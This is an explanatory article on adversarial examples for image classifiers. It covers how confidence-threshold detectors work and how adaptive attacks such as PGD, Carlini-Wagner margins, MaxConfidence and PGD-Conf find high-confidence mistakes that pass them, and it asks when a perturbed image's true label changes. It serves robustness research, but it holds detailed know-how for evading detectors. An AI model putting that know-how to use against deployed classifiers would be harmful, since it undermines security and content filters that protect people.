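# Adaptive attacks on confidence-based detectors of adversarial examples, and when evading the detector changes the true label

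## Adversarial examples, confidence scores and detectors

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a classifier mislabels it, while its true label stays the same. The true label is the class that a reference judge, usually a panel of people, assigns to the input. For example, an attacker might change the pixels in a photograph of a frog by amounts too small to notice, so that a person still sees a frog but the classifier labels it "truck".

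Some defences try to catch the classifier's mistakes rather than prevent them. They add a detector, a rule that accepts or rejects each input. The simplest detector rejects any image on which the classifier has low confidence. An attacker who knows this rule will look for images that the classifier misclassifies with high confidence.

### From pixels to a confidence score

An image classifier takes the brightness values of an image's pixels and computes one raw score, or logit, for each class. Logits can be negative or positive and have no natural scale. The class with the largest logit is the classifier's answer. To get something that reads like a set of probabilities, most classifiers apply the softmax function, which takes the exponential of each logit z and divides it by the sum of all the exponentials:

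pₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ))

Suppose a classifier has three classes, cat, dog and frog, and computes the logits 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1 for an image. The exponentials of these logits are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.11. Dividing each by their sum, about 11.21, gives probabilities of 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10. Confidence is the largest probability, here 0.66. If a change to the image raises the cat logit from 2.0 to 4.0, its exponential rises to 54.60 and the confidence to 0.93. Adding the same amount to all three logits would not change the probabilities, because they depend only on the differences between logits.

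Most of the experiments use three public image datasets. MNIST contains 70,000 greyscale pictures of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels. SVHN (Street View House Numbers) contains colour photographs of digits from house-number signs. CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 colour pictures of animals and vehicles, each 32 by 32 pixels, divided into ten classes.

A classifier's confidence score is not a reliable estimate of the probability that its answer is correct. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to an MNIST classifier and got an average confidence of 91%. They attributed this to the softmax's exponential, which turns small additions to the logits into large changes in the output. On CIFAR-10, their network's wrong answers had an average confidence of 80%. Confidence was still useful for ranking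 answers, since a randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one 93% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 97% of the time on MNIST. A confidence threshold can therefore catch many ordinary mistakes without extra computation.

That finding still holds. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, compared confidence with a score that takes more computation and measures whether a prediction stays the same when the image is slightly rotated, blurred or changed in similar ways. On unaltered images, confidence was better at identifying errors in every family of models they tested.

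### How far an attacker may move an image

An attacker who may change an image without limit can replace it with another one, so experiments impose a limit. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) defines an adversarial example as an altered input x′ that the classifier gets wrong and whose distance from the original x is at most ε, the perturbation budget. The definition assumes that changes this small do not alter the true class.

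Most papers use one of two distances to measure how much an image has changed. The L-infinity distance is the largest change to any single pixel value. The L2 distance is the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Which of two edits is smaller can depend on the distance used. For example, in a 784-pixel MNIST image with brightness from 0 to 1, turning one black pixel white gives a distance of 1 by both measures. Raising every pixel by 0.1 instead gives an L-infinity distance of 0.1 but an L2 distance of 2.8.

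Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2020), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, used fairly typical L-infinity budgets of 0.3 on MNIST and 0.03 on SVHN and CIFAR-10. A change of 0.03 is just under eight of the 255 brightness steps in a standard digital image. The MNIST budget can reasonably be ten times as large. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) pointed out in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that an MNIST pixel records little more than ink or no ink, and that people read the digits easily through changes of about that size.

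Goodfellow and colleagues also explained how such small changes could have such a large effect. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of n pixel values, with weights of average size m. An attacker who changes every value by ε, upwards where the weight is positive and downwards where it is negative, raises the score by ε × m × n. The L-infinity distance is still ε, however many pixels the image has. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values (three colours for each pixel), so with weights of average size 0.1, an ε of 0.03 would raise the score by about 9. In the three-class example, a shift of 2 raised the confidence from 0.66 to 0.93.

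Over a short distance, a real network behaves enough like a weighted sum for the recipe to work. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, where the loss is a number that grows as the probability of the right class falls. The sign of the gradient at each pixel shows whether raising or lowering that pixel's value increases the loss. The fast gradient sign method moves every pixel once, by the full ε, in the direction that increases the loss.

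Projected gradient descent (PGD) replaces the single jump with many small steps, and after each step it returns the image to the permitted region. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard attack. One step reads

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ, y)) )

where y is the correct class, α is the step size and Π is the return. Take a pixel that starts at 0.50, with a budget of 0.03 and steps of 0.01. The permitted range is 0.47 to 0.53. Three upward steps bring the pixel to 0.53, and if a fourth takes it to 0.54, the return sets it back to 0.53. (A second limit keeps every value between 0 and 1, since no pixel can be blacker than black.) Under an L2 budget the return works on the whole image at once, shrinking the total change until its length is ε.

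Because the search can end at a mediocre result, attackers run it repeatedly from random points inside the region and keep the best outcome. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 starting points for each of several images and found that the final losses were close together. They conjectured from this that no attack using only gradients would do much better, though they granted that isolated better points might exist. An attacker can also replace the ordinary loss in PGD with another quantity, such as the confidence in a wrong class.

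### Setting the threshold, and what it costs

A confidence-based detector accepts an input when the confidence is at least a threshold τ. Stutz and colleagues set τ using only correctly classified, unaltered images, and allowed the detector to reject at most 1% of them. For example, one could set τ to the eleventh-lowest confidence among 1,000 such images, so that the detector rejects ten. For the network they designed to work with a detector, τ was about 0.6 on SVHN. Because this method uses no attacked images, nobody can tune the threshold to the attack being tested.

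Two rates describe how the detector affects honest users. The clean acceptance rate is the share of correctly classified unaltered inputs that it accepts, which is 99% under this rule. The false alarm rate is the share of all unaltered inputs that it rejects, including those the classifier would have got wrong. If a classifier is right on 900 of 1,000 unaltered images, and the detector accepts 891 of those 900 and rejects 31 of the other 100, the clean acceptance rate is 99% and the false alarm rate is 4%. Of the 40 rejected images, 31 would have given the user a wrong classification.

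A detector's benefit can be measured by the undetected rate, which is the share of attacked inputs that both fool the classifier and pass the detector. The meaning of "false positive" varies between the original papers. In Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), *Feature Squeezing*, it is an unaltered image that the detector flags. Stutz and colleagues count unaltered images as the positives, so their false positive is an attacked image that gets through.

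Stutz and colleagues tried stricter thresholds, lowering the clean acceptance rate to 98% and 95%, but their results improved only slightly and the detector rejected many more clean images. The softmax formula suggests why. For the confidence to reach τ, the top logit must exceed the next one by at least ln(τ / (1 − τ)), which is 0.4 for a threshold of 0.6, 2.2 for 0.9 and 4.6 for 0.99. An attacker who can move logits by several units may have little difficulty producing any of these gaps.

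### Why low confidence looked like a sign of attack

A classifier's decision boundary is where its answer changes. On the boundary, the two largest logits are equal, so the two classes have equal probability and neither can exceed one half. An attack that looks for the smallest possible change stops just past the boundary, where confidence is low. *SafetyNet* (2017) notes that DeepFool, an attack of this kind, adds just enough change to flip the answer and so cannot give the wrong class high confidence. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images*, likewise observed that attacked images left at around 50% confidence are easy to tell from clean ones, whose confidence is mostly higher.

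*An Ambiguity Measure for Recognizing the Unknowns in Deep Learning* (2023) proves that a model has low confidence near its decision boundaries and high confidence everywhere else. However, the proof measures distance between features, the numbers that the network computes just before the logits. A tiny change in pixels can cause a large change in features, and the theorem doesn't limit how large.

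The confidence of attacked images therefore depends a good deal on when the attack stops. Xu and colleagues measured this in 2017 on 100 CIFAR-10 images per attack:

| Attack | How it works | Average confidence | L2 change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Unaltered test images | 92% | 0 |
| JSMA | Changes a few pixels strongly, stops when the answer is the target class | 40% | 5.5 |
| DeepFool | Seeks the smallest L2 change | 73% | 0.24 |
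| Fast gradient sign | One step of full size | 85% | 0.86 |
| Basic iterative method | Repeated small steps, as in PGD | 95% | 0.37 |

The JSMA attacks in the table, which targeted the class the classifier rated least likely, have the largest L2 change and the lowest confidence. The repeated-step attack made a change less than a tenth as large, yet the network was more confident in the resulting wrong answers than in its answers to ordinary test images. These results don't fit well with the finding of Chen, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples Detection beyond Image Space*, that larger perturbations go with higher confidence, which they used to look for the attacks with the smallest perturbations. That rule may hold for attacks that stop at the decision boundary, but an attack that continues past it can produce a high-confidence wrong answer with a small perturbation.

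Early work already showed that networks can misclassify adversarial examples with high confidence. In 2014 Goodfellow and colleagues used the one-step method to fool an MNIST network on 89.4% of attacked images, at an average confidence of 97.6%. In 2026 Kalita and Singh found the same pattern using PGD with a budget of 2/255, or two brightness steps. When they compared a clean image with an attacked one, the clean image had the higher confidence in only 37% of pairs, below the 50% expected by chance. Neither attack was designed to get past a confidence threshold.

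### An attacker who knows the rule

An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it targets. Carlini and colleagues argue that no other test of a defence is worth much. They follow a principle that cryptographers have used since the nineteenth century, which is to assume that the enemy knows how the system works. A defence may keep a small, replaceable secret such as a key, but its design will become known. To adapt to a confidence-based detector, the attacker only needs to search for an input that the model misclassifies with high confidence, rather than any input it misclassifies. A recent detector paper, *AEGIS* (Boughdiri, Msahli and Bifet, 2026), treats this weakness as settled, noting that adaptive attacks can cause errors while keeping confidence high.

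How much harder this makes the attack is less settled. Hendrycks and Gimpel tested it on CIFAR-10 in their 2016 work on detecting adversarial images. They required each attacked image to produce class probabilities about as uneven as those of a typical clean image. Without this requirement, every attack succeeded, with an L2 change of 0.43. At three levels of strictness, the requirement lowered the success rate to between 63% and 83% and raised the L2 change to between 1.1 and 2.8. They concluded that an attacker can evade the detector, but only by making the image worse.

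That experiment measured the change in pixels but did not test what people saw. An L2 change of 2.8, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, is about thirteen brightness steps per color value. That may be visible, but it seems much smaller than the change needed to turn a picture of a frog into one of a truck. A better classifier might require larger and larger changes for higher confidence, until the only way to get a confident "truck" was to draw something that people would also call a truck. The detector would then have passed an image whose true label had changed, and the classifier would be correct. If the classifier's answer differs from an input's original label and is confident enough to pass the detector, must the input's true label have changed?

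## The true-label condition: when an altered input still counts as an attack

Whether an image that passes the detector is still an attack depends on what people would call it, so a formal definition needs a symbol for their verdict. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, write O for a "labelling oracle". It gives every image its true label, or the symbol ⊥ if people cannot make out any class in it. Let f(x) be the classifier's answer for an image x. An attacker who starts from a correctly classified x evades the detector with an altered image x′ when four conditions hold:

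- the answer is wrong: f(x′) ≠ O(x′)
- the detector accepts the image: the confidence at x′ is at least τ
- the change is within budget: ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε
- the true label is unchanged: O(x′) = O(x)

A program can check the confidence and the distance in a fraction of a second, but it cannot compute O, which stands for people judging the images. Testing three attacks on the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, with five judges per image, would take 150,000 human judgements. Researchers therefore compare the classifier's answer with y, the original image's label, and record a success whenever f(x′) ≠ y. This comparison proves an error only if the true label of x′ is still y, as the usual definition of a budget assumes.

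Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, call this "label propagation" because it copies the original's label onto every image near it. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) instead requires, as part of its definition, that an adversarial change leave the true label unchanged. Someone still has to look at the images to check whether this holds. For *Concept-based Adversarial Attack* (2025), five annotators voted on whether each attacked image still showed the same item as the original.

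### What can happen to the label

Suppose an attacker alters a picture of a frog so that the classifier will answer "truck". People may still see a frog. They may see nothing they can name, or disagree about what it is. Or they may see a truck. (They could also see something else, such as a cat, and then "truck" is still wrong.) The standard score compares the classifier's answer with the original label, "frog", in every case:

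| What people see | Classifier answers "truck" | Classifier answers "frog" |
|---|---|---|
| A frog | Wrong (standard score: wrong) | Right (standard score: right) |
| Nothing clear | No right answer (standard score: wrong) | No right answer (standard score: right) |
| A truck | Right (standard score: wrong) | Wrong (standard score: right) |

When people see a truck, the standard score is wrong whichever answer the classifier gives. It either credits the attacker with an error the classifier did not make or misses one it did make. If people cannot tell what the image shows, the classifier should abstain. A detector that accepts such an image has failed, even though the image does not meet the definition of an adversarial example.

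### How far an image is from another class

If the perturbation budget is large enough, staying within it doesn't guarantee that an image keeps its true label. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the L-infinity budget is 0.5. An attacker can then set every pixel to 0.5, because no pixel starts more than 0.5 away from that value. This turns any image, whether of a frog or a truck, into the same uniform grey square.

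A smaller budget leaves more of the digit visible. With the common MNIST budget of 0.3, an attacker trying to grey out a digit can raise the black background to 0.3 and lower the white ink to 0.7, which leaves the digit paler but easy to read. With a budget of 0.4, the gap between ink and background shrinks to 0.2. An attacker who wants to turn the digit into a different one would do better to fade some strokes and draw others.

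The risk to a given image depends on its distance from the ground-truth boundary, where the true label changes. Tramèr and colleagues define this distance as the size of the smallest change Δ that takes the image into another class:

ε*(x) = min { ‖Δ‖ : O(x + Δ) ∉ {y, ⊥} }

Because of the ⊥ in the formula, turning an image grey does not count as changing its class, so an image may become unreadable under a change smaller than ε*. A budget below ε*(x) cannot move x into another class. But ε* differs from image to image, and computing it would require a formula for O. ε* can also be small. Tramèr and colleagues show an MNIST 3 that becomes a 5 when 20 of its 784 pixels change.

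Pixel distance also poorly predicts what people notice. Tramèr and colleagues took a photograph of a goldfinch from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and replaced the bird with a pineapple, an L2 change of 19. Random noise of the same size, spread over the whole photograph, was imperceptible, so any L2 limit that allows the noise also allows the pineapple.

They prove that finding a distance measure that solves this is as hard as solving the classification problem. If a measure placed every image closer to all the images of its own class than to any image of another class, one could always correctly label a new image by copying the label of the nearest labelled one.

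A budget can also rule out changes that don't alter the true label. Gilmer and colleagues tested the MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues had trained to resist L-infinity changes of 0.3. The test altered only background pixels more than two steps from the ink, so the digit stayed the same. The network misclassified every altered image. These images were so far from the originals that a budget large enough to include them would also have included digits of other classes.

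### Images that change class while the classifier's answer stays the same

If a change within the budget can alter the true label, a classifier that ignores every change within the budget will sometimes be wrong. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) looked for these errors in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*. They call an image an invariance-based adversarial example if its true label has changed but the classifier's answer has not, although such an image is not an adversarial example in the ordinary sense.

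The first experiment used an artificial problem in which a formula gives the true label. Each point has 500 coordinates and lies on one of two spheres with the same centre and radii of 1 and 1.3. The point's true label is the sphere it lies on. The classifier estimates a point's distance from the centre using only 490 of the coordinates, and it classifies nearly 100% of test points correctly.

If an attacker moves a point from the inner sphere to the outer sphere by enlarging only its ten ignored coordinates, its true class changes but the classifier's answer doesn't, because the classifier doesn't use those coordinates. To make an ordinary adversarial example, the attacker starts with a point on the outer sphere, shrinks the 490 coordinates the classifier uses, and enlarges the ignored ten to keep the point on that sphere. The classifier then places it on the inner sphere.

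No such formula exists for handwritten digits, so Jacobsen and colleagues used a program to change the digit and people to confirm the change. The program takes a digit, say an 8, and searches the training images of other digits for the closest match, after small shifts and rotations. If that is a 3, the program groups the pixels that differ into clusters and copies just enough clusters from the 3 to turn the 8 into a 3. A second version, for L-infinity budgets, moves the 8 towards the 3 as far as the budget permits, and neither version uses the classifier.

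Forty people judged the results, and half of the images each person saw were ordinary test digits. The label counted as changed if at least 70% of the judges chose the same new digit. All the judges gave the same label to 98 of the 100 ordinary digits, and more than 90% of them agreed on each of the other two.

When the program could change individual pixels by any amount, it changed an average of about 26 per image. Of 100 such images, 48 took a new label, 34 kept the old one and 18 had no agreed label. With an L-infinity budget of 0.3, 14 took a new label and 74 kept the old one. The 2020 paper by Tramèr and colleagues, who include everyone who wrote the earlier paper, gives 55 and 21 instead of 48 and 14. They may have counted any new label that got more votes than the others, since 55 plus the 34 and 18 they repeat is more than 100.

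The 2020 paper also added a budget of 0.4 and a set of 50 images that one author made by hand in an image editor that enforced the budget. The table gives the share of images whose label changed. The last two columns cover only those images and show how often a classifier gave them the new label.

| Change allowed | New label (program) | New label (by hand) | Undefended network agrees | PGD-trained network agrees |
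|---|---|---|---|---|
| A few pixels, by any amount | 55% | – | 80% | 56% |
| All pixels, by up to 0.3 | 21% | 26% | 33% | 0% |
| All pixels, by up to 0.4 | 37% | 88% | 51% | 16% |

The PGD-trained network had learned to keep its prediction under L-infinity changes of up to 0.3. It never gave the new label to images whose true class had changed within that budget. The share of hand-made images that changed class rose from 26% to 88% when the budget increased from 0.3 to 0.4, perhaps because at 0.4 an original stroke can fade almost into the background.

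Zhang and colleagues (2019) published an MNIST classifier with a proof that, for 87% of test images, no change of up to 0.4 would move it from the correct test label. Tramèr and colleagues ran it on their 100 program-made images, altered within that limit. Its answers matched the original labels 96% of the time but the judges' labels only 63% of the time. On the hand-made images, it agreed with the judges 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but it concerns the original labels, which were no longer the true labels for many of the altered images.

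The digit experiments show that a change within a standard budget can alter an image's true label. They don't measure how often this happens in an ordinary attack, because both the program and the human editor were trying to change the digit. Tramèr and colleagues also found that networks trained to resist larger changes disagreed with people more often on these images. According to *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023), nobody had yet found a way to improve resistance to invariance-based examples without losing resistance to ordinary ones.

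An image can also lose its label without gaining a new one. Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, searched for images that were at least a given distance from a correctly classified original but that the network still gave the same label. On CIFAR-10, at an L2 change of 16, the objects had become coloured noise, yet the network's confidence stayed at about 1.0. A confidence-based detector set to reject 5% of clean images rejected none of the altered ones.

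The evidence that people could not recognise these images is weak, because the pilot study had only five participants. Borji relied mainly on a second, separately trained network, which still classified 49% of the images correctly. Its accuracy was only about 15% with random noise of the same size, so some trace of the original class had apparently survived the designed change.

### How often ordinary attacks change the label

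Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) give the most direct figures for photographs in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They trained a CIFAR-10 classifier to resist L-infinity changes of up to 8/255 and attacked it with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks that includes versions of PGD. The classifier correctly labeled 73.71% of the 10,000 attacked test images, a record at the time. Under the standard scoring, the other 2,629 all counted as successes for the attacker.

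Three members of the research team and the AI model GPT-4 then labelled those 2,629 images, marking each answer as low or high confidence. The three people later labelled the unaltered versions too. Accuracy was on average 25% lower on the attacked versions. The team counted an image as valid if at least two of the four judges gave the original label, or if one of the people did so with high confidence. Under this rule, 1,902 images were valid and 727 were not.

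In 39% of the invalid images, a majority of the people chose the same wrong class as the classifier. The team calls these images "deceptive", and some clearly show the wrong class. The other invalid images showed no clear object. So of all the images that the standard score counted as successful attacks, about 72% kept their label, 17% became ambiguous and 11% changed to the class the classifier had chosen. Leaving out the invalid images raises the classifier's accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%.

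These shares are rough. The three people worked on the project, knew that the images had been attacked and had to pick one of ten classes even if they couldn't recognize anything. The rule is lenient, since one confident person can outvote three judges who saw something else, so it may miss some changes of label. It may also count images that were unclear to begin with as changed by the attack, because it uses only the answers to the attacked versions.

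The classifier was also unusually robust. In the simplified model of *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022), an attack on a robust classifier has to change features closely tied to the true label, whereas an attack on an ordinary classifier exploits features that have little to do with it, so people's answers stay the same. Much smaller changes also fool ordinary networks. The DeepFool attacks that Xu and colleagues measured in 2017 had an average L2 change of 0.24, while changing every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives an L2 change of 1.7. For an ordinary network, the share of attacked images that no longer fit their original label is probably far below the 28% that Bartoldson and colleagues found.

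AutoAttack also searches for any error, whatever the classifier's confidence, and no detector screened these images. The 11% therefore does not estimate how often an image that passes a confidence threshold has had its true label change to the target class. Later work calls an image that meets both conditions a deflected example.

Few people have repeated this test since. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) disputes the assumption that a change of 8/255 never alters the class people see. Its evidence is that a lecture audience chose the same wrong labels as the model for two attacked images from CIFAR-100 (a dataset like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes). However, the audience chose from a short list, and people may pick a label they would never have thought of because the other options seem worse. *Salient Information Preserving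 Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) reports a survey of 330 people, but they were asked whether an image had been altered. People can notice noise in a picture of a frog and still see a frog, so their answers don't show whether the class they saw had changed.

In a larger study, *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested whether robust classifiers place class boundaries where people do. They took four ImageNet classifiers trained to resist changes of 4/255 and used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures. Each picture was designed so that two of the classifiers would confidently disagree, for example with one labelling the picture "lion" and the other "golden retriever". The pictures were not altered versions of photographs, so there was no perturbation budget and no earlier label to preserve.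 Sixty people chose between the two classes, with ten judging each picture.

Each classifier matched people's choices about half the time, between 48.6% and 51.3%. The average had to be 50%, because whichever class a person chose, exactly one of the two classifiers had also chosen it. The individual classifiers could have differed, but none of the four did noticeably better than the others. People mostly agreed with each other, and the majority view of the other participants predicted a person's choice at least 85% of the time. Even a robust classifier can therefore be confident about a picture that most people would put in another class. Participants could say they were guessing but could not answer "neither", so some pictures may have been closer to meaningless than these figures suggest.

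### Whether losing the label defeats the attacker

For some attackers, an image that has lost its true label is useless. Gilmer and colleagues describe someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match and has to get it past an automatic copyright filter. Viewers will put up with cropping or a wide border, but they must be able to watch the fight. Similarly, someone who posts intimate pictures to harass a person needs that person to stay recognisable. A detector that let through only images whose true label had changed would stop both attackers.

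A thief with a stolen phone has no such constraint. The phone's face recognition must classify the picture as the owner, but nobody else will look at it, so either meaningless noise or a mask would do. If the mask were good enough, a panel of people would also label the picture "owner", and the classifier would be right by the definition of a true label. The thief would still have unlocked the phone, and the owner cares about who is holding it, which a panel can't judge from what the picture looks like.

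Sometimes the attacker is better off fooling people as well. Gilmer and colleagues expect an impostor at a checkpoint with a camera and a guard to prefer a good prosthetic disguise to patterned glasses that fool only the camera. Similarly, they point out that if an adversarial cheque made the bank's software read a larger amount than people see, a teller who looked at the image would reverse the payment. Ordinary forgery also changes the amount the teller reads. In 2018 they could not find a convincing real case in which the attacker had to make a change that nobody could detect.

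Most of these attackers also don't have to start from a given image and stay within a budget. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest that drops both requirements and relies on human judges instead. Defenders submit a classifier that labels each image "bird" or "bicycle" or abstains. Attackers get full access to the classifier and may submit any image they like. A single confident mistake breaks the defence, and the first defence to survive for 90 days wins the main prize. Defenders aren't penalized when the classifier abstains on an attacker's image, but it must correctly label at least 80% of a private set of clean images, so it cannot abstain on everything.

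At least three people judge each submitted image, and it counts only if all of them answer "definitely yes" for one class (bird or bicycle) and "definitely no" for the other. The object must also be real, complete and unobstructed, and fill at least half the picture. There is no original image whose label must be preserved. The attacker wins if the judges are unanimous and the classifier confidently chooses the other class. Attackers therefore can't win by reducing an image to noise, or by turning a bird into a bicycle that the classifier correctly labels a bicycle.

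Because the judges must be unanimous, a win is hard to dispute. The unanimity rule also excludes mistakes on pictures that most people, but not all, can read, some of which would have passed the 70% rule that Tramèr and colleagues used. If the contest used cheques, a good forgery would not win, because the judges would also read the forged amount.

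## How an attacker searches for high-confidence mistakes

An attacker has to find an altered image that passes the detector before anyone can judge whether the image has kept its true label. The search uses the standard score, which counts any answer other than the original label y as a mistake. An accepted mistake is one with confidence of at least τ. Attackers can search for accepted mistakes in several ways, and their choice matters to defenders too, because a weak search can make a weak detector look strong.

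### Why the usual objective falls short

Ordinary PGD maximises the loss −ln(p_y), where p_y is the probability of the correct class. Suppose there are three classes, the true class is A, and the detector's threshold is 0.9. The attacker has found two altered images:

| Altered image | A | B | C | Loss | Confidence | Detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 3.9 | 0.50 | Rejects |
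| Second | 0.05 | 0.93 | 0.02 | 3.0 | 0.93 | Accepts |

The first image has the higher loss, so an attacker who selects by loss will keep it and discard the only one that works.

The loss depends only on the true class's probability, not on how the other classes share the rest. With ten classes, the true class could fall to zero while the other nine have about 0.11 each. But if a wrong class has a probability of 0.93, the true class has at most 0.07. With only two classes, lowering the true class's probability is the same as raising the wrong class's, because whatever one loses the other gains.

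Ordinary PGD still produces many confident mistakes. When the logit of a wrong class rises slightly, the loss rises in proportion to that class's current probability. If B is well ahead of C, PGD therefore pushes B harder, and B's lead tends to grow. This is probably why the repeated-step attack that Xu and colleagues measured in 2017 reached an average confidence of 95% without being designed to. But in the first image above, B and C are almost level, so PGD pushes both up at nearly the same rate and the confidence stays near one half. There may therefore be many accepted mistakes even when ordinary PGD finds none.

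### Asking for a lead of κ

One remedy is to choose a target class t and demand that its logit beat all the others by a set margin, κ. The Carlini–Wagner attack of 2016, named after its two inventors, does this by minimising

L(x′) = max( max{zₖ : k ≠ t} − zₜ , −κ )

The inner maximum is the largest logit among the other classes. In the earlier example with logits of 2.0 for cat, 1.0 for dog and 0.1 for frog, an attacker aiming for "frog" starts with a loss of 2.0 − 0.1 = 1.9. The loss reaches zero when frog's logit equals the largest of the others, and becomes negative when frog's is larger. It stops falling at −κ, when frog's logit leads by the required margin κ.

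The original attack has no fixed budget. It minimises the squared L2 change plus c × L, and tries several values of the constant c to balance the size of the change against the attack's success. CleverHans' *attacks module*, the documentation for an open-source library of attacks, explains that a higher margin gives a more strongly misclassified image but a larger L2 change. The library's default margin is zero, so the image only has to change the classifier's answer. Testing a confidence-based detector with this default gives it the low-confidence images it detects best. An attacker with a fixed budget can drop the distance term and run PGD on L alone.

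The margin needed for a given threshold follows from the softmax formula. Dividing its top and bottom by the target's exponential gives

pₜ = 1 / (1 + Σ e^(zₖ − zₜ))

where the sum covers the other K − 1 classes. If the target leads each of them by at least κ, no term in the sum exceeds e^(−κ), so

pₜ ≥ 1 / (1 + (K − 1)e^(−κ))

This is at least τ whenever κ ≥ ln((K − 1)τ / (1 − τ)). For ten classes and a threshold of 0.99, κ must be at least ln(9 × 99), or about 6.8. The minimum falls to about 4.4 for a threshold of 0.9 and 2.6 for a threshold of 0.6.

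These margins cover the worst case for the attacker, in which the nine other classes are tied. If one of those classes has almost all the remaining probability, the smaller leads given earlier, such as 4.6 for a threshold of 0.99, are enough. An attacker who wants the smallest change can therefore start with a low κ and raise it until the detector accepts the image.

Working with logits also avoids a numerical problem. If the classifier gives "frog" a probability of 0.0001, a small rise in the frog logit raises the probability by only about one ten-thousandth of that amount. At still lower probabilities, the computer may round the gradient to zero, which leaves the search with no direction to follow. The gradient of the difference between two logits doesn't shrink just because the probability is small.

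### MaxConfidence: trying every wrong class

The margin attack needs a target class, and the attacker may not know which wrong class will be easiest to reach. In 2018 Goodfellow, Qin and Berthelot proposed MaxConfidence, an attack on confidence thresholds that tries every wrong class. For each one, it searches for the permitted image with the highest probability for that class. It then keeps whichever of the K − 1 results has the highest probability.

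If each search finds the true maximum and τ is above one half, MaxConfidence finds an accepted mistake whenever one exists. The proof is short:

1. Suppose some permitted image x* is an accepted mistake. The classifier gives it a wrong class j with a probability of at least τ.
2. The search for class j considers every permitted image, including x*, so its result gives j a probability at least as high as x* does.
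3. MaxConfidence keeps the highest result over all wrong classes, so the image it returns gives some wrong class a probability of at least τ.
4. Since τ is above one half, no other class can match that probability. The wrong class is the classifier's answer, and the detector accepts it.

The last step fails for lower thresholds. Suppose τ is 0.4 and only two altered images are possible. One has probabilities of 0.55 for the true class A and 0.45 for B. The other has 0.30 for A, 0.40 for B and 0.30 for C. MaxConfidence picks the first because its probability for B is higher, but the classifier still correctly predicts A. The attack misses the second image, which is an accepted mistake. With such a low threshold, an attacker must check that the wrong class is also the classifier's prediction.

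The procedure does not depend on the threshold τ, so an attacker can run it without knowing τ. For the same reason, a researcher can use one set of attacked images to test every threshold above one half.

The guarantee holds only if the underlying optimiser is optimal, according to CleverHans's description of the attack. No practical optimiser is optimal for a large network. Even if each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image could only go up by ε, go down by ε or stay the same, the number of possible images would have 1,466 digits, far too many to check. In practice, the attacker runs PGD for each class, and PGD can stop at a local peak when there is a higher one elsewhere in the region. An unsuccessful search therefore doesn't prove that there are no mistakes the detector would accept.

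*New CleverHans Feature* (Goodfellow, 2018) shows how much the optimiser matters. Goodfellow ran MaxConfidence on an MNIST network with a budget of 0.3, first with 40 PGD steps per search and then with 1,000 smaller steps. The longer search was stronger. Combining both searches with random noise made the attack slightly stronger again, and repeated starts helped further. The procedure and the network were the same throughout, so the weaker runs had missed mistakes that the stronger ones found.

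### PGD-Conf: following the leading wrong class

MaxConfidence needs nine searches for each CIFAR-10 image and 999 for a dataset with a thousand classes. In 2020 Stutz and colleagues introduced an attack, PGD-Conf, that covers all the wrong classes in one search. It maximises

F(δ) = max{ pₖ(x + δ) : k ≠ y }, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

where δ is the change to the image. At each step the search raises whichever wrong class currently has the highest probability.

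With exact maximisation, PGD-Conf and MaxConfidence would reach the same value, because the highest probability over all images and wrong classes doesn't depend on whether the image or the class is chosen first. With gradient-based searches, they can reach different values. Suppose the wrong classes B and C start with probabilities of 0.03 and 0.02. PGD-Conf first raises the probability of B and may get stuck at 0.70, although a search aimed at C from the start would have reached 0.95. Restarting from other points makes this less likely.

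One round of the attack, under an L-infinity budget, works as follows:

1. Compute the gradient of F with respect to the pixels and take its sign.
2. Combine 10% of this new direction with 90% of the running average from earlier rounds. This is momentum, which keeps the search from changing course at every small bump.
3. Take a trial step in the combined direction and return the image to the permitted region.
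4. Compute F again. If it has risen, keep the new image. Otherwise go back to the previous image and divide the step size by 1.1.

The last step, called backtracking, helps keep the search from jumping back and forth over a narrow peak. The step size starts at 0.001, a thirtieth of the SVHN budget, and shrinks to about 0.0001 after 24 failed attempts. The direction also changes during these attempts. The image doesn't move, so its gradient stays the same, and the running average turns further towards that gradient each time.

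Stutz and colleagues started the attack once from the unaltered image and ten times from random points around it. They chose each random point's distance from the image uniformly between 0 and ε. If they had instead drawn points uniformly from the whole region, almost all would have been near its edge, because the region has thousands of dimensions.

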